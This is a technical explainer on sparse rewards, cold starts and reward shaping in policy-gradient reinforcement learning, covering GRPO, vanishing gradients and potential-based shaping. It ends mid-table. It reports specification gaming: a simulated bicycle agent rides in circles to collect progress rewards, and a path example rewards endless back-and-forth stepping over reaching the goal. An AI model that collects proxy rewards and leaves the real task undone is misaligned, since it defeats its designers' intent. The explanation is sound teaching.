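# Reward shaping versus sparse rewards in policy-gradient reinforcement learning: why cold starts fail and what relieves them

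## Policy gradients, sparse rewards and the cold start

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical score called the reward. It has produced programs that play video games, control simulated robots and, in the past few years, solve hard mathematics problems and repair software. Whoever sets up the training has to decide what earns reward. The obvious choice is to reward only the finished job, with one point for a correct answer or a won game and nothing for anything else. This reward matches the goal exactly, but a program that never finishes the job never earns a point, so nothing in its experience shows which actions to repeat.

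Reward shaping is the classic response to sparse rewards. To speed up learning, the designer adds smaller rewards for progress towards the goal. This can work very well, but the program may learn to collect the small rewards instead of doing the task. A very small example of how the learning works shows why designers take that risk.

### A pole on a cart

CartPole, the exercise in George Washington University's *Addressing Sparse Rewards*, has a pole balanced on a cart that slides along a track. The *agent* is the program that controls the cart. Fifty times per simulated second, it receives the *state*, which here is four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It responds with an *action*, a push to the left or right. The attempt ends when the pole tips more than 12 degrees from upright, the cart strays too far from the centre, or 500 steps have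 passed.

The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions. In modern work it is usually a neural network with adjustable parameters, written θ, and its output is a probability for each action, say 0.6 for left and 0.4 for right. One complete attempt, sampled from those probabilities, is a *rollout* (many papers write "episode" or "trajectory"). The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some step onwards:

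$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value. Language models are normally trained with γ = 1, which means no discounting.

The same terms apply to a language model. The state is the prompt plus the text generated so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the rollout is the whole answer.

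CartPole has two reward functions. The default gives +1 for every step, so a rollout's undiscounted return equals its number of steps. This is a *dense reward*, one that arrives at many steps or takes many values, so that failed attempts can still be ranked. The alternative gives −1 on failure and 0 at every other step. This is a *sparse reward*, one that depends only on the final outcome or arrives at a few rarely reached points, and is zero elsewhere.

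With the sparse version and no discounting, every failed rollout has a return of −1, whether the pole stayed up for 20 steps or for 400. Only a rollout that survives to the time limit gets a different return, which is 0. With discounting at γ = 0.99, a fall on step 20 gives a return of about −0.83 and a fall on step 100 gives about −0.37, so later failures get higher returns. Sparsity alone therefore need not stop learning. Learning depends on whether the rollouts that the current policy produces get different returns.

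### The policy gradient

The *policy gradient* is the direction in parameter space that raises the expected return. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, gives the basic form as

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

J(θ) is the expected return, and π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the policy assigns to the action a_t it took in state s_t. Moving the parameters along the gradient of the logarithm of that probability makes the action more likely. The return G_t scales the step, and a negative return reverses its direction. 𝔼 is an average over rollouts, which the program estimates by running the policy some number of times. Overall, the update makes actions more likely when high returns followed them.

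The reward enters this formula only as a multiplier. The method doesn't require a model of the cart's physics, because the physics does not depend on θ and drops out of the gradient. It also doesn't require a model of how the reward depends on the actions, so a script that compares an answer with the answer key and outputs 1 or 0 is enough. This makes the method very general, but because the reward is a multiplier, a rollout with zero reward contributes nothing to the update. The formula has no other source of information about where better behaviour might lie.

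The formula is also very noisy when used unmodified. Suppose three CartPole rollouts under the dense reward have returns of 20, 30 and 100. All three returns are positive, so the update pushes up the probability of every action in all three rollouts, including the ones that dropped the pole after 20 steps. It pushes hardest on the actions in the 100-step rollout, so the policy eventually learns to favor better actions, but this can take a great many rollouts.

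The standard fix is to subtract a *baseline*, a reference level for the return. With the average, 50, as the baseline, the three weights become −30, −20 and +50, and the update now discourages the actions taken in the two short rollouts. A baseline that depends on the state but not on the action leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the action probabilities must sum to one and a push that is the same for every action therefore cancels out on average. The baseline does reduce the variance, which is how much the gradient estimate changes from batch to batch. Lambert points out that the variance tends to be worse under sparse rewards, where returns are 0 or 1 and do not cluster.

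The return minus the baseline estimates the *advantage*, which is how much better an action or a rollout did than expected. The baseline can be a plain average or a *critic*, a second learned function that predicts the return from each state. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the training loop with a critic. The program samples a rollout, computes the return from each step onwards and subtracts the critic's prediction for that step. It then uses the difference to correct the critic and to weight the policy update.

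### PPO and GRPO

Most recent work on language models uses one of two policy-gradient algorithms or a close variant. The two differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which takes several update steps on each batch of rollouts. This saves data but is risky, because after a few steps the policy is no longer the one that produced the batch. PPO therefore tracks the ratio between the new and old probability of each action, and removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band, for instance 0.8 to 1.2. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 without it. The negative average was due to one task, on which the unclipped version did very badly. PPO normally uses a critic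 to estimate advantages, which can differ from step to step within a rollout.

For a language model the critic is a burden. It is typically another network about as large as the policy, and since the reward usually comes only with the last token, it is hard to train one whose predictions are accurate at every token. For these reasons *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped it and introduced GRPO, group relative policy optimization. GRPO samples a group of G answers to the same question, scores each one, and computes the advantage of answer i from the scores r₁ to r_G alone:

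$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Every token in the answer then gets the same A_i. Take a group of eight answers with a reward of 1 for a correct one and 0 for a wrong one. If four are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer −1. If only one is correct, its advantage is about +2.65 and the seven wrong ones get about −0.38 each, so a rare success is reinforced strongly. Some later variants leave out the division by the standard deviation, because it inflates the updates from questions on which nearly all the answers score alike. The drawback, Lambert notes, is that these can be the hard questions where one lucky answer is the most valuable in the batch.

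Both algorithms often come with a penalty on *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q:

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence of P from Q is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as P puts weight on outcomes that Q makes unlikely. In language-model training, P is the current policy and Q is usually a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning began, so penalizing the divergence keeps the policy near its starting point. Many recent projects that train models to reason omit this penalty.

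### When every attempt fails

If all eight answers are wrong, every reward is 0, the mean is 0, and so is every advantage. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The policy then learns nothing from the eight rollouts. The *cold start* is the early phase of training when the policy succeeds so rarely that this happens almost every time, and a sparse reward gives almost no gradient. *GanitLLM* (2026), a project on mathematical reasoning in Bengali, defines the cold-start problem as a group of rollouts with no correct solution.

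Some papers use "cold start" for the remedy rather than the problem. In *InftyThink+* (2026), it means a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning begins, so a run "without cold start" is the one exposed to the problem.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) give a clear demonstration of the cold start problem in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. In their main task, the model has to produce a particular film quotation about a box of chocolates. The sparse reward is 1 if the exact string appears and 0 if not, with a penalty for rambling. Before reinforcement learning, they used supervised training to make the quotation more likely in some copies of a model and less likely in others. The copies that had seen more of the quotation learned quickly, while those in which it was suppressed never learned to produce it.

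Among the unmodified models, Qwen2-7B initially produced the string about 3.5% of the time and learned after a 40-step plateau. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and failed to learn. These two models also differ in size, so the comparison alone would prove little, but the larger Qwen3-8B, which lacked the quotation, failed too. These results don't establish a universal threshold, because the number of rollouts per step matters as much as the success rate.

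Clay and colleagues also built a dense reward for the same task, based on edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that separate the model's output from the target. They conclude that with a dense and correct reward, a model can learn behaviour that it had almost no chance of producing at the start. However, few real tasks have a signal like edit distance, which can rank wrong answers by how close they are to the target.

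A reward that is sufficient for one task can give too little signal on another. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a video-generating model on puzzles with a success-or-failure reward. This was enough for mazes, which the model could already solve fairly often. On Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets, and FlowFree, where the player joins coloured dots with paths, initial success was close to zero and the reward gave little useful signal. The stall is not always permanent. In *GanitLLM*, ordinary GRPO struggled at first on the easier of two test sets but caught up after several hundred steps, while on the harder one it stagnated.

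### Two neighbouring problems

Cold starts and noisy gradients are different problems. When gradients are noisy, some rollouts succeed and some fail, so the estimate swings from batch to batch, and more rollouts, a better baseline or smaller steps will help. In a cold start, the estimate may stay at zero. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run that shows the difference, in which a 14-billion-parameter model was learning to fix real bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of problems from software repositories. A series of fixes had stopped the run from destroying the model, and by step 146 training was stable. But the average reward was flat at about 0.18 (it had been 0.196 at step 16), and only about 5% of rollouts passed any test. The model had gained no new ability to solve bugs.

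The other related problem is *credit assignment*, working out which actions earned the reward. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separate it from exploration with a simple game in which the agent must pick up a key and later use it to open a door with a reward behind it. The agent needs exploration to stumble through the whole sequence for the first time, and credit assignment to learn afterwards that the key mattered and the wandering in between did not. The cold start is a problem of exploration. Pignatelli and colleagues considered it a fundamental open question how many successes a method needs before credit assignment can take over.

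Credit assignment gets harder as rollouts get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) puts a single reasoning answer at roughly 500 to more than 30,000 tokens, and a task with many rounds of tool use at 100,000 to 500,000 or more. Under GRPO, one bad command near the beginning of such a task gets the same penalty as dozens of sensible ones after it. This problem often occurs together with a shortage of successes. In the bug-fixing run, successes were scarce, and it was impossible to tell from the final reward which of about ten rounds of commands had mattered.

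A cold start ends when rollouts begin to score differently from one another, and two kinds of remedy can bring this about. The first changes the reward to distinguish between failures, usually by rewarding partial progress. One version, potential-based shaping, provably leaves the best policy unchanged. The second brings in a policy that already succeeds sometimes, by training on its successes, copying its choices or, as in *S-GRPO* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026), adding a known correct answer to any group in which every sampled answer failed. Rewarding partial progress does not always work. On a graph-search problem, *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) found that dense rewards failed when the model's success rate was zero, while adding easier instances got learning started.

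## A corridor with one reward at the end: why the gradient vanishes

An agent starts at one end of a corridor 20 steps long. At each step it chooses between two actions: one moves it forward and the other ends the attempt. The correct action can differ from step to step, and the untrained policy gives each action a probability of one half. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the far end and nothing otherwise, so it has to choose correctly 20 times in a row to get any reward.

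This policy succeeds with probability (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. Suppose the program samples 10,000 rollouts before each update. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.0095$$

or about 1%.

To get the gradient, give each step i its own parameter θ_i, which sets the probability of the correct action through the logistic curve, p_i = 1/(1 + e^(−θ_i)). The expected return J is the product of the 20 probabilities, and its derivative is

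$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_i} = (1 - p_i)\, p_1 p_2 \cdots p_{20} = \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 4.8 \times 10^{-7}$$

That is about 5 in 10 million. If the agent earned a point for every correct step instead, the derivative for the first step would be about 0.5, a million times larger.

The exact gradient is tiny but positive for all 20 parameters, so it points the right way. A program that could compute it would eventually solve the corridor, taking about 240,000 updates at a learning rate of 1. Nearly half of those updates would go into raising the success rate from one in a million to two in a million. After that, progress speeds up because the gradient grows with the success rate.

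In practice, a policy-gradient program estimates the gradient from its rollouts. In 99 batches out of 100, every reward is zero, so the estimate is zero and the parameters don't move. In the remaining batch, a single success gives each parameter an estimated gradient of 0.5/10,000, which is about 100 times too large. The estimates average to the correct gradient over very many batches, but a run of 50 batches, or half a million rollouts, has a 62% chance of ending with the policy exactly where it started. A larger learning rate can compensate for a small exact gradient, but when the estimate is zero, the update is zero at any learning rate.

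### Flat even with exact gradients

Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, proved a general version of this calculation. Their chain has H + 2 states with four actions in each, a reward only at the far end, and a discount factor of H/(H + 1). Suppose that the policy gives every action some probability, but gives the correct one less than 1/4 in every state. For long enough chains, the norm of the exact gradient is then at most (1/3)^(H/4), while the policy's expected return falls short of the best possible by at least

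$$\frac{H+1}{8} - \frac{(H+1)^2}{3^H}$$

With H = 1,000, the gradient is smaller than 10⁻¹¹⁹ and the shortfall is at least 125. 32-bit floating-point arithmetic would round that gradient to zero.

The same bound covers higher derivatives, up to an order of about H/(40 log 2H). At H = 1,000 this includes the second derivative, which measures curvature. Some optimization methods use curvature to escape flat regions where the gradient alone gives no direction, but the proposition implies that the curvature here is too small to help them. The size of a vanishing gradient therefore doesn't distinguish a nearly optimal policy from one that almost never gets near the reward.

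Agarwal and colleagues note that their proposition applies to methods that search for a policy with a small gradient, and that other algorithms can solve the chain efficiently. E³ and R-MAX, two older algorithms that keep track of what they have tried and seek out what they haven't, need a number of samples that grows only polynomially with the length of the chain. In the 20-step corridor, a program that remembers which action ended each earlier attempt needs at most 21 attempts, because each failure permanently rules out one wrong action. This kind of record-keeping works when the program can list the states and return to them, which is impractical for the set of all possible texts.

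A separate obstacle can slow policy gradients down even when exploration is no problem. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, studied the standard *softmax* policy, which turns a score for each action into a probability. They assumed exact gradients, a policy that starts out uniform, and attempts that begin in every state equally often. Even so, they constructed a problem with at most three actions per state in which the number of updates needed to come reasonably close to the optimum is at least of the order of

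$$\frac{1}{\eta}\,|S|^{\,2^{\,c/(1-\gamma)}}$$

Here η is the learning rate, |S| is the number of states and c is a constant. With discount factor γ, the agent looks ahead roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, and the exponent itself grows exponentially with this horizon.

Learning is slow in this construction because delays compound along a chain of key states. If one state needs time T, the state two places later needs at least about T^1.5. In a softmax policy, the gradient for an action's score also has the action's own probability as a factor, so an action that has become unlikely recovers slowly. Li and colleagues designed this problem to be as hard as possible, and ordinary tasks need not behave like it.

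The *natural policy gradient*, a variant related to PPO that rescales the update, avoids this problem when gradients are exact. Agarwal and colleagues showed that it then comes within ε of the optimum in at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates, regardless of the number of states. It would also solve the corridor quickly, because the rescaling in effect divides each step's gradient by the probability of reaching that step. But a program that learns from rollouts has no information about steps it has never reached, so rescaling can't help it.

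### Groups in which every answer fails

The corridor is an extreme case, since a language model usually has some chance of success from the start. But GRPO learns by comparing answers within a small group, so a group with no correct answer provides no gradient. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, a group of G answers contains no correct one with probability (1 − p)^G. For p = 1% and G = 8, this is 0.99⁸, or 92%, so about 92% of the effort spent on such questions produces no learning.

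| Success rate on the question | All 8 answers fail | All 16 answers fail | All 64 answers fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 94% |

Larger groups help a lot at a success rate of 10% but hardly at all at 0.1%. Groups in which every answer is correct also give no gradient, so a group of G answers, each correct with probability p, gives no gradient with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G.

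Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* that the average success rate can understate the share of useless groups. A model that always solves half of its questions and never solves the other half has an average of 50%, yet every group is useless. If it solved every question half the time, only one in eight groups of four would be useless. They proved that uneven success rates can never lower the share of useless groups below the share predicted from the average.

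They then measured the share of groups that gave no gradient during training. Qwen3.5-9B trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, in groups of four answers. Of 800 logged groups, 55% were all wrong and 14.5% all right, so 69% gave no gradient. If every question had a 25% success rate, about where the model began, the expected share would be 32%. Over seven runs with different random seeds, accuracy rose only from 25.5% to an average of 28.4%. With groups of eight, which require generating more answers per question, it reached 81.7%, so the model was evidently capable of far more than it achieved with groups of four.

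*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes how loss and accuracy in such a run can appear stable even though the updates have stopped doing anything. The share of useless groups is a better warning sign. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports a share of 85% at the worst point of training. In *Train Less, Learn More* (2026), the share of problems with only wrong answers correlated at −0.86 with relative performance across checkpoints. This correlation can't establish the cause, since a weaker model also gets more problems completely wrong.

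Nie and colleagues gave every correct answer an advantage of +1 and every wrong answer −1, instead of subtracting the group's mean, so that an all-wrong group still produces an update. Accuracy rose to 73.8% with groups of four and to 85.8% with groups of eight.

This doesn't solve the corridor problem. A fixed reference level is a constant baseline, so it doesn't change the direction of the expected gradient. An attempt that fails at step 12 now gets a penalty, which lowers the probability of the wrong action at step 12 but also of the 11 correct actions before it. Averaged over many failures, these changes almost completely cancel, still leaving about one part in a million. The estimate is no longer exactly zero, but nearly all of it is noise. This fits their finding that the gains were largest for moderately weak models above some minimum level of ability.

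### When all likely answers score the same

With GRPO, a larger group sometimes turns a zero into a useful signal. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, identified a problem that no number of samples removes. They proved that for any prompt x

$$\|\nabla_\theta J_x(\theta)\| \le 6\, L\, c_x\, \sigma_x^{2/3}$$

J_x is the expected reward on the prompt, L is the length of the output in tokens, and c_x measures how sensitive the network's raw outputs are to changes in its parameters. σ_x is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own answers to that prompt, and as it goes to zero, so does the exact gradient.

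Training on a prompt moves probability from some answers to others. If all the answers the model is at all likely to give have the same reward, moving probability among them doesn't change the expected reward, so the gradient vanishes. A model whose answers all score 0.6 gets as little gradient as one whose answers all score 0. The gradient can therefore vanish with a reward that has many possible values, just as it can with a success-or-failure reward. Razin and colleagues proved a similar bound for PPO.

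They looked for such prompts in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the small language models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three datasets had many prompts where the reward was low on average and barely varied. One was NarrativeQA, where the model has to answer questions about a passage but often continued the passage instead. On that dataset, the variation in reward before training correlated at 0.48 with how much reinforcement learning changed the reward, and at only 0.05 with how much supervised training changed it.

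Poor exploration could explain those results just as well, so they ran a second set of experiments in which exploration was perfect. They used image and text classification tasks with so few labels that they could check the reward of every label and compute the exact gradient. First they trained each model to spread its probability over several labels per example. Then they rewarded a single label with +1 and all others with −1, choosing for some examples a label that the first stage had left out. Reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, while supervised training reached one quickly. For a simplified linear model, they proved that the time needed grows at least as fast as 1/σ² for reinforcement learning, but only as the logarithm of 1/σ for supervised learning. At σ = 0.001, ignoring constants, 1/σ² is a million and the logarithm of 1/σ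 is about seven.

Three standard adjustments failed to help on NarrativeQA, where the default settings gave an average training reward of 0.101:

- Learning rates 10, 100 and 1,000 times higher gave between 0.012 and 0.053. A higher rate enlarges the whole batch's update, so the prompts with little variation still count for almost nothing beside the others. Adam, the usual optimizer, rescales updates but has the same limitation.
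- Raising the *temperature*, which flattens the model's probabilities so that it samples unusual answers more often, gave between 0.044 and 0.077.
- An *entropy bonus*, an extra reward for keeping the probabilities spread out, gave between 0.011 and 0.080.

Temperature and entropy bonuses do produce a gradient, but there are so many possible texts that it is unlikely to point towards better ones. In the corridor, for example, the starting policy is uniform, so its entropy is already at its maximum, yet it succeeds only once in a million attempts. A short round of supervised training beforehand did work, bringing the reward to 0.537.

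### How the signal falls with the length of the task

The corridor also shows why long tasks are much harder than short ones. For a single rollout, the estimated gradient of each parameter is 0.5 with probability 1 in 1,048,576 and 0 otherwise. The *signal-to-noise ratio*, its mean divided by its standard deviation, is about (1/2)¹⁰, or roughly 1 in 1,000. Averaging N rollouts multiplies this ratio by √N, so the signal matches the noise after about a million rollouts here, and after about a trillion in a corridor of 40 steps.

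Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) proved the general case in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*. If a task has n parts, and the policy completes each with probability p after completing the earlier ones, the signal-to-noise ratio under a reward for final success is proportional to p^(n/2). In one of their simulations, the policy needed more than 12 million samples to succeed once.

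If the whole rollout instead gets partial credit equal to the fraction of parts completed, the ratio falls only as 1/√n, under some conditions on how the parts depend on one another. If each segment gets credit for its own progress, the ratio grows as √n when the parts are independent and stays roughly constant when each part depends on the last, as in the corridor. These results assume that the parts succeed or fail independently and that p is the same for every part, but a real proof or program will have some parts that are much harder than others.

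Their method, *progressive point matching*, gives this kind of credit without a person scoring each step. It needs one reference solution per problem, and a language model can extract a list of intermediate results from that solution. The program cuts each rollout into segments, and a second language model judges how many of these results the rollout has reached by the end of each segment. The reward for a segment is the increase in that number.

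A plain count of intermediate results would favour policies that collect them over policies that find a quicker route to the answer. Fu and colleagues therefore give full credit for earlier results once a later result makes them unnecessary, so a correct final answer earns the maximum reward by any route. Provided some policy can always reach the goal, the new reward then has the same best policies as the original.

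They tested the method with Qwen3-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, on GSM-Infinite, which generates arithmetic word problems of adjustable length. The table gives success rates after 400 million training tokens, where n measures the length of the shortest solution.

| Training reward | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 13% | 6% | 6% |
| Final answer only | 68% | 8% | 9% |
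| Point matching, one score per rollout | 76% | 33% | 9% |
| Point matching, scored by segment | 65% | 42% | 19% |

Scoring by segment did slightly worse than the plain reward on the short problems, where the starting model already solved 13%. At n = 16, the plain reward barely improved the model, while scoring by segment reached 42%. At n = 24, only scoring by segment made much difference.

The results on real mathematics are less clear-cut. On Polaris, a set of competition-style problems, point matching solved 26% of the training problems on the first attempt, against 20% for ordinary GRPO. On unseen problems from the same source, it solved 46%, against 44% for GRPO. GRPO did better on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, with 56% against 54%, and slightly worse on that year's HMMT competition.

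The method helped more on problems chosen because the starting model had failed all 16 attempts at them. There it beat both GRPO and POPE, a method that starts the model off with part of a reference solution. When both were tested with a limit of 16,000 tokens per answer, a policy trained with a limit of 4,000 did better than one trained with 8,000. The 8,000-token policy had learned to guess early and stop. Fu and colleagues suspect that training pushed it to finish within the limit, whereas the 4,000-token policy never finished an answer in training and earned its reward entirely from intermediate results.

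### Late rewards or missing experience

Point matching makes rewards more frequent, but it also adds knowledge from a reference solution. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) provides a way to tell which matters more. It compares two learners given the same fixed set of rollouts. One receives the reward earned at each step (*process feedback*), and the other receives only the total at the end (*outcome feedback*).

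Their method for the second learner is to look for a function that assigns a reward to every step in such a way that the sums match the observed totals as closely as possible. The learner can then use these estimates as if they were step-by-step rewards. The resulting error in the estimated return of a new policy is at most of the order of

$$H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

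H is the number of steps, N the number of rollouts, |ℛ| the number of candidate reward functions, and δ the probability that the guarantee fails. C is the *coverage coefficient*, the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the pair occurs under the new policy to how often it occurs in the data. Learning from process feedback also requires a number of rollouts proportional to C, so outcome feedback is no harder statistically, up to factors polynomial in H.

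A single number at the end of each attempt can convey a lot. Suppose the corridor is changed so that a wrong action doesn't end the attempt, and the agent learns at the end how many of its 20 choices were right. The random policy takes each correct action half the time, so C is only 2, even though it gets all 20 right only about once in a million attempts. With the totals from a few dozen attempts, the agent can work out the correct action at each step by simple algebra.

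In the original corridor, the random policy takes the correct final action once in 1,048,576 rollouts, so C is 1,048,576. Process feedback doesn't help, because the task's own reward is zero at each of the first 19 steps, and seeing those zeros gives the learner no more information than seeing only the total. If half the rollouts come from someone who knows the way, C drops to 2 or less, and the learner needs no reward besides the one at the end.

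So the cold start comes from missing coverage, meaning that the data contain too little of the behaviour that leads to reward. The delay before the reward is a lesser difficulty. A teacher or a set of demonstrations can supply the coverage directly. Shaping differs from process feedback in Jia and colleagues' sense because it adds rewards that the task lacks. These can lead the policy into parts of the task that it would otherwise hardly ever reach.

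The theorem takes the data as given, but a policy-gradient learner has to produce its own. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied learners that have to explore. Their algorithm is optimistic, meaning that it favours the explanations that predict a high return among those that fit its experience, and tests them. The number of rollouts it needs is roughly proportional to H³ and to the coverage coefficient of the best possible dataset. In the corridor that coefficient is at most 4, so the problem is easy for this algorithm, as it is for E³ and R-MAX. But each round requires solving an optimization problem that is impractical for large networks. Chen and colleagues also found a family of two-step problems in which outcome feedback requires exponentially more rollouts than process feedback, so the equivalence does not hold for every problem once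 the learner has to explore.

The polynomial factors can also be large. In Jia and colleagues' bound, the number of rollouts needed for a given accuracy grows with the cube of the number of steps, a factor of 8,000 for 20 steps and a billion for 1,000. This is an upper limit, and real tasks may need far fewer. The result also doesn't guarantee that PPO or GRPO will extract the information in the data. Jia and colleagues suggest that any advantage of process feedback in practice probably comes from such limitations of the algorithms.

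Language models benefit least from the theorem. It requires the data to cover only individual actions in individual states, not whole successful rollouts. This greatly reduces the data needed when many routes pass through the same state, as in the friendlier corridor. But when a model writes text token by token, the state is everything written so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same state. As Jia and colleagues note, covering the last state then means covering the entire answer.

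## The simulated bicycle that rode in circles: shaping that keeps the best policy

Rewards for progress can keep a policy from ever finishing its task. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem when they trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, 1998).

*Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Randløv, 1998; Danish for "How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?") describes the balancing stage, which went well. The program received the bicycle's lean, the angle of the handlebars and how fast both were changing. At each step it chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to shift the rider's weight. Its only feedback was a penalty when the bicycle fell over. In one run, the longest of the first 151 rides was 7 metres. Over 40 runs, the program needed an average of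 about 500 falls to learn to balance. The penalty was sparse, but there was no cold start, because an untrained rider falls often enough to get plenty of feedback.

A bicycle that merely stays upright may never come near a goal, so Randløv and Alstrøm added a reward for driving towards it. In their first experiments they gave no penalty for driving away from it, and the program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

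If the bicycle earns one point for each metre it gains towards a distant goal and loses none for moving away, riding in a circle with a radius of 30 metres earns 60 points per lap. The bicycle gains 60 metres on one half of the circle, loses them without penalty on the other, and can repeat the lap indefinitely. Randløv and Alstrøm used Sarsa, which learns a value for each action instead of following a policy gradient. But circling earned more under this reward, so a better algorithm would only have learned to circle sooner.

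### Charging for the way back

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to reward progress without making circles profitable. The designer chooses a *potential function* Φ, which assigns a number to each state, usually a higher one nearer the goal. A step from state s to state s′ then earns the added reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

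where γ is the task's own discount factor. This is *potential-based shaping*. Without discounting, a step back costs exactly as much as the step forward earned.

Klassen (2016) gives a small example in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the 1999 paper. Each step along a path loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. If every step in the right direction also earns a bonus of 3, a step forward earns 2 points and a step back loses 1. The pair gains 1 point, so going back and forth forever scores more than reaching the goal. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the path, a step forward still earns 2 points, but a step back now loses 4. The pair then loses 2 points, as it did before shaping.

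The theorem says that any policy that is optimal with these added rewards is also optimal without them, and vice versa. It holds for any choice of Φ, even a bad one. To see why, add up the discounted shaping rewards over a rollout that visits the states s₀, s₁, ..., s_N, as Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, does:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

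The step that arrives at each intermediate state s_t adds γᵗΦ(s_t), and the step that leaves it subtracts the same amount, so the discounted shaping rewards sum to γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The first term is zero if the potential is zero where the rollout stops. In a task that never ends, discounting shrinks that term to zero as N grows, provided the potential is bounded. In both cases, the total is −Φ(s₀). The agent's actions don't affect its starting state, so shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount and preserves their ranking.

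The idea predates its use in reinforcement learning. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* trace a similar result to Porteus's 1975 work.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an added reward can't be written as a difference of potentials, then there is some task in which adding it makes a worse policy the best one. They chose the physics and original reward of that task to produce this failure, so such an addition can still be harmless in a particular task. For example, adding a second copy of the task's own reward doubles every return and doesn't change how policies rank. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

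To test whether shaping also speeds up learning, Ng and colleagues used a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. The agent could try to move in any of four directions, and each step gave a reward of −1. A move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. Since a move toward the goal makes about 0.8 steps of progress on average, they estimated the value of a cell as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8, and used this as the potential. A cell 8 steps away has a potential of −10 and a cell 7 steps away has −8.75, so moving closer adds 1.25 to the reward. The agent learned faster with this potential, or with half of it, than with no shaping.

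In a harder version, the agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential depended on the number of flags collected and a rough guess of the total time needed. This also sped up learning, even though the guess ignored where the flags were.

These potentials approximate V\*(s), the best expected return from each state, because knowing V\* exactly would mean having already solved the task. If Φ did equal V\*, the best action in every state would earn zero on average and every other action would earn less, so the agent would only have to look one step ahead.

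### Four cells and the policy gradient

The proof shows that this kind of shaping keeps the best policy, but not whether it helps a policy-gradient learner reach that policy faster. A shorter version of the corridor from the previous section helps to answer that question. The rules are the same, but there are only four cells, numbered 1 to 4, and a step forward from cell 4 reaches the goal. The untrained policy succeeds once in 16 attempts on average.

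Let the potential equal progress, so Φ is the number of the cell, and zero once the attempt is over. With no discounting, there are five possible rollouts:

| Outcome | Added rewards | Sum of added rewards | Task reward | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in cell 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Fails in cell 2 | +1, −2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Fails in cell 3 | +1, +1, −3 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Fails in cell 4 | +1, +1, +1, −4 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
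| Succeeds | +1, +1, +1, −4 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

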